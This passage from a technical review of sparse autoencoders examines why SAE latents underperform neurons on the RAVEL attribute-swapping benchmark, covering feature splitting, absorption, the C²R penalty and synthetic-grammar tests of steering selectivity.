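If this explanation holds for RAVEL, latents should catch up once a mask trained on interventions replaces the classifier. Chaudhary and Geiger's test and MIB both used such masks, and latents still didn't beat neurons overall. Poor selection may therefore explain some of the deficit in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but probably not in the later ones. The steering results don't help much here because they don't show whether other attributes stayed the same. The output score could also be misleading in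 RAVEL, where the patch is at the city's name. A latent there can control the country without making "France" the next word, because attention can carry the information to later tokens.

The cleanest check would be to take one SAE and test all four combinations of classifier or mask with latents or neurons.

### Concepts divided among many latents

SAEs often split a concept into several narrower latents. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics latent that splits into latents for algebra, geometry and other branches. A country latent could similarly split into latents for French ports, French suburbs and so on.

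Splitting alone shouldn't be a problem for a mask, which can switch on as many latents as it needs. It becomes a problem when a new city activates a French latent that was inactive for every training city, because the mask couldn't be trained on that latent. If this explained the shortfall, Cause scores should be low on unseen cities and good on cities seen in training. All 40 cities in the GPT-2 small test were seen in training, and the best SAE still only tied with neurons, so missed latents probably don't explain that result.

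There is good evidence that splitting is common, though. Shafran and colleagues broke 50 hidden vectors into their SAE parts and checked whether each latent's published description related to the text. Weighted by size, only 29% of the parts did. The figure for their mixture of factor analyzers was 96%, but they judged its parts differently, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. They argue that an SAE scatters a multidimensional concept over many directions without linking them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* suggests adding split latents to the selection, because latents whose directions resemble a classifier's tend to steer about equally well.

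An experimenter could isolate the effect by training masks on 50, 100, 200 and 400 cities and testing them all on the same unseen cities. If masks miss latents that didn't appear in training, Cause should rise much more for latents than for neurons as the number of training cities grows.

### Latents that carry several attributes at once

A latent can also cover too much. Suppose the vector for a city is the sum of three perpendicular unit vectors, one each for its continent, its country and the city itself. Paris is then Europe + France + Paris, and Tokyo is Asia + Japan + Tokyo. The table lists three dictionaries that reconstruct both cities exactly and shows, for each one, what happens to Paris when the experimenter swaps whichever latents carry the country.

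| Dictionary | Activations for Paris | Total | Paris after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | European city 1, France 1, Paris 1 | 3 | Europe + Japan + Paris |
| Country and continent together | French and European city 1.41, Paris 1 | 2.41 | Asia + Japan + Paris |
| One latent per city | Paris 1.73 | 1.73 | Asia + Japan + Tokyo |

Only the dictionary with separate latents can represent Paris as Japanese but still in Europe. However, if there are enough latents, training favors the other two dictionaries because the sparsity penalty is proportional to the total activation.

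The dictionary in the middle row shows feature absorption. It may still have a latent for European cities that fires for Rome, but this latent doesn't fire for Paris because the French latent covers that attribute instead. Absorption can lower Cause as well as Isolation. Suppose an SAE has a France latent that fires for Lyon, but a Paris latent includes France's direction and leaves the France latent at zero. Swapping the France and Japan latents works for Lyon, but for Paris it adds Japan without removing France. Comparing directions wouldn't reveal this problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a latent can have the right direction but not activate when the concept is present.

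Jin and colleagues prove that standard training favours absorption in a simplified setting with two latents. If the general part of a vector has strength $z_1$ and the specific part has strength $z_2$, separate latents have a total activation of $z_1+z_2$. A merged latent has an activation of $\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2}$, which is always smaller. Training a top-k SAE similarly favours merging, because it frees one of the limited number of active latents.

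Their method, C²R, adds a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. It pairs each latent with the one whose direction is most similar, takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations, and adds the two results. Consider ten European cities, one of them French, and ignore the city-specific directions. With separate latents, the European latent contributes $\sqrt{10}=3.16$ and the French latent contributes 1, for a total of 4.16. With absorption, the contributions are $\sqrt 9 = 3$ and 1.41, for a total of 4.41. The C²R penalty is therefore lower for separate latents, whereas the ordinary penalty is lower with absorption (10.41 versus 11). C²R also weights each pair by the squared similarity of the two directions, so unrelated latents don't merge.

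The new penalty doesn't favour removing absorption completely. In Jin and colleagues' formula, it is lowest when the share of the general part that the specific latent absorbs is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}+1},$$

where $R$ compares the general latent's total squared activation on inputs without the specific part to the total squared strength of the specific part. They measured a median $R$ of about 82 in real SAEs, which gives an $\alpha$ of 0.1.

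On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, C²R reduced splitting and absorption compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and reconstructed the vectors about as well. The RAVEL score stayed about the same. Jin and colleagues present this as a success because the penalty did no harm, but it is also evidence, though not strong evidence, against absorption as the main reason for low scores. SAEBench measures absorption on the first letters of words, and C²R may not have changed the latents for cities much. C²R improved the scores on two other SAEBench tests that involve interventions.

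Results from Matryoshka SAEs give some support to the absorption explanation. These SAEs had less splitting and absorption than C²R but worse reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues found that they scored highest on RAVEL at ordinary levels of sparsity. Better reconstruction therefore can't explain their lead.

A more direct test would be to take one SAE, split the cities by whether the general latent for their country or continent is active, and score each group separately. If absorption is the cause, failures should be concentrated among the cities where the general latent is inactive.

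### Other changes to training

Vafaii and colleagues reported a gain for BeFOND but no neuron score to compare it with. The mixture of factor analyzers mostly beat neurons on city attributes, but it isn't an SAE.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives further evidence that more training data doesn't help. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 on RAVEL, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values match fully trained ones on RAVEL, so much of an SAE's score may come from having thousands of directions for the mask to select from.

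### A test with four known concepts

With real text, nobody knows exactly which concepts an SAE should find. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by generating sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The paper uses 382,884 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and varies how often certain values occur together, such as science and positive sentiment.

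They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with four kinds of SAE:

- ReLU SAEs, the standard design.
- Top-k SAEs.
- SpADE, which activates latents according to how close the hidden vector is to stored points.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the hidden vectors of two sentences.

They also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text, which identified the concepts about as well as most of the SAEs trained on the generated sentences.

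To see how concepts map onto latents, they trained classifiers on the latents and measured how much each latent $i$ contributed to predicting each concept $j$. If $P_{i\cdot}$ is the distribution of latent $i$'s importance over the concepts, and $Q_{\cdot j}$ is the distribution of concept $j$'s importance over the latents, then

$$D_i = 1-H(P_{i\cdot}),\qquad C_j = 1-H(Q_{\cdot j}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Disentanglement $D_i$ is 1 if a latent helps to predict only one concept. Completeness $C_j$ is 1 if a single latent does all the work for a concept. In every kind of SAE, disentanglement was high and completeness was low, so most latents tracked one concept but each concept was spread over many latents. Classifiers needed about ten latents before adding more brought little improvement, and with ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

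From these results, one would expect that changing a latent affects only its own concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this by steering. For each value, such as "science", they trained a classifier on the model's last layer and used its gradients to pick the latent with the greatest estimated effect. They set that latent to five times its maximum activation, added the reconstruction error back, and measured how the last-layer probabilities changed. The selectivity of the latent $\hat f_i$ chosen for value $i$ is

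$$S_i=\frac{|\Delta_i(\hat f_i)|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_j(\hat f_i)|},$$

where $\Delta_j(\hat f_i)$ is the change in the log-probability of value $j$, and the sum covers the values of the other concepts. Independence has the same numerator, but its denominator adds up the effects of the other concepts' latents on value $i$. The table gives the mean of each score, with the highest in parentheses. The values 0.1 and 0.9 in the headings are the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

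| Model | SAE | Independence (0.1) | Independence (0.9) | Selectivity (0.1) | Selectivity (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | ReLU | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) |
| Pythia | Top-k | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) |
| Pythia | SSAE | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) |
| Gemma | ReLU | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) |
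| Gemma | Top-k | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.76) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) |
| Gemma | SSAE | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.51) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects, which are measured on seven to nine of the 11 values, add up to four times the intended effect. The average side effect is therefore about half as large as the intended effect. The typical latent is still more selective than one that changed every value equally, which would score between 0.11 and 0.14. A few latents had intended effects larger than all their side effects combined.

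Reconstruction error can't explain these side effects, because the experiment added the error back. Reconstruction quality didn't predict selectivity either. At a correlation of 0.1 in Gemma, the ReLU SAE explained 98.6% of the variance with about half of its latents active, while the top-k SAE explained 78.1% with under 1% active. Both had a selectivity of 0.25. The experiment also selected latents by their estimated effects, not just by what they detect.

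The results don't transfer directly to RAVEL. Steering to five times the maximum pushes the model well outside its normal range, which may exaggerate side effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues also steered with one latent at a time, whereas a mask can combine latents so that some side effects cancel. The table has no scores for neurons, so it doesn't show whether latents are worse than neurons.

They next steered with two latents together, and the result agreed almost perfectly with the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00). They conclude that the latents act on disjoint (non-overlapping) subspaces, even though the latents don't give independent control.

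This is possible because later layers may use both subspaces for both concepts. Suppose the science latent moves the hidden vector by $(1,0)$ and the positive-sentiment latent moves it by $(0,1)$. Suppose also that later layers respond to a change of $(u,v)$ by raising the log-odds of science by $3u+v$ and of positive sentiment by $u+3v$. Steering with the science latent then raises science by 3 and sentiment by 1, while steering with the sentiment latent raises science by 1 and sentiment by 3. Using both raises each by 4. The directions are perpendicular and the effects add up, but each latent affects both concepts. Similarly, swapping a France latent could change the continent if later layers also use its direction to answer questions about the continent.

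The high $R^2$ is weaker evidence for disjoint subspaces than it seems. In this example, the effects would add even if both latents moved the vector in the same direction, because the later layers respond linearly. The result may mainly show that these models' later layers respond almost linearly to such changes.

### Attributes that the model stores together

The model itself may store some attributes together, in which case every method should fail to separate them. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, this happened with country and language, and with latitude and longitude.

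But this explanation doesn't fit other attributes. On unseen cities in Llama2-7B, MDAS separated the continent from the other attributes fairly well, while the SAE's latents mostly failed to change it. Better scores than DAS's are also possible, since the two shared-task entries that Arad and colleagues describe clearly beat it on city attributes. Joint storage may lower the highest possible score, but latents score well below what other methods have already reached.

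Mueller, Lee and colleagues also checked that their four concepts were separable in the model. Linear classifiers identified each concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others, so the information is available separately. Later layers may still connect the concepts, however, so some side effects of steering could come from the language model.

When attributes are correlated, it is hard to tell whether the model or the SAE has merged them. Because every French city in the example is European, the SAE can reduce its total activation by merging the two attributes, even if the model stores them separately. The same correlation could also lead the model to store them together. To test which is responsible, an experimenter could train a model on facts about several thousand invented cities, with countries and languages assigned at random, and confirm with MDAS that the model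 separates country from language. They would then train one SAE on text about all the cities and another only on text about cities where the country determines the language. If only the second SAE's latents mixed the two attributes, the cause would be the SAE's training, since both SAEs would be trained on activations from the same model.
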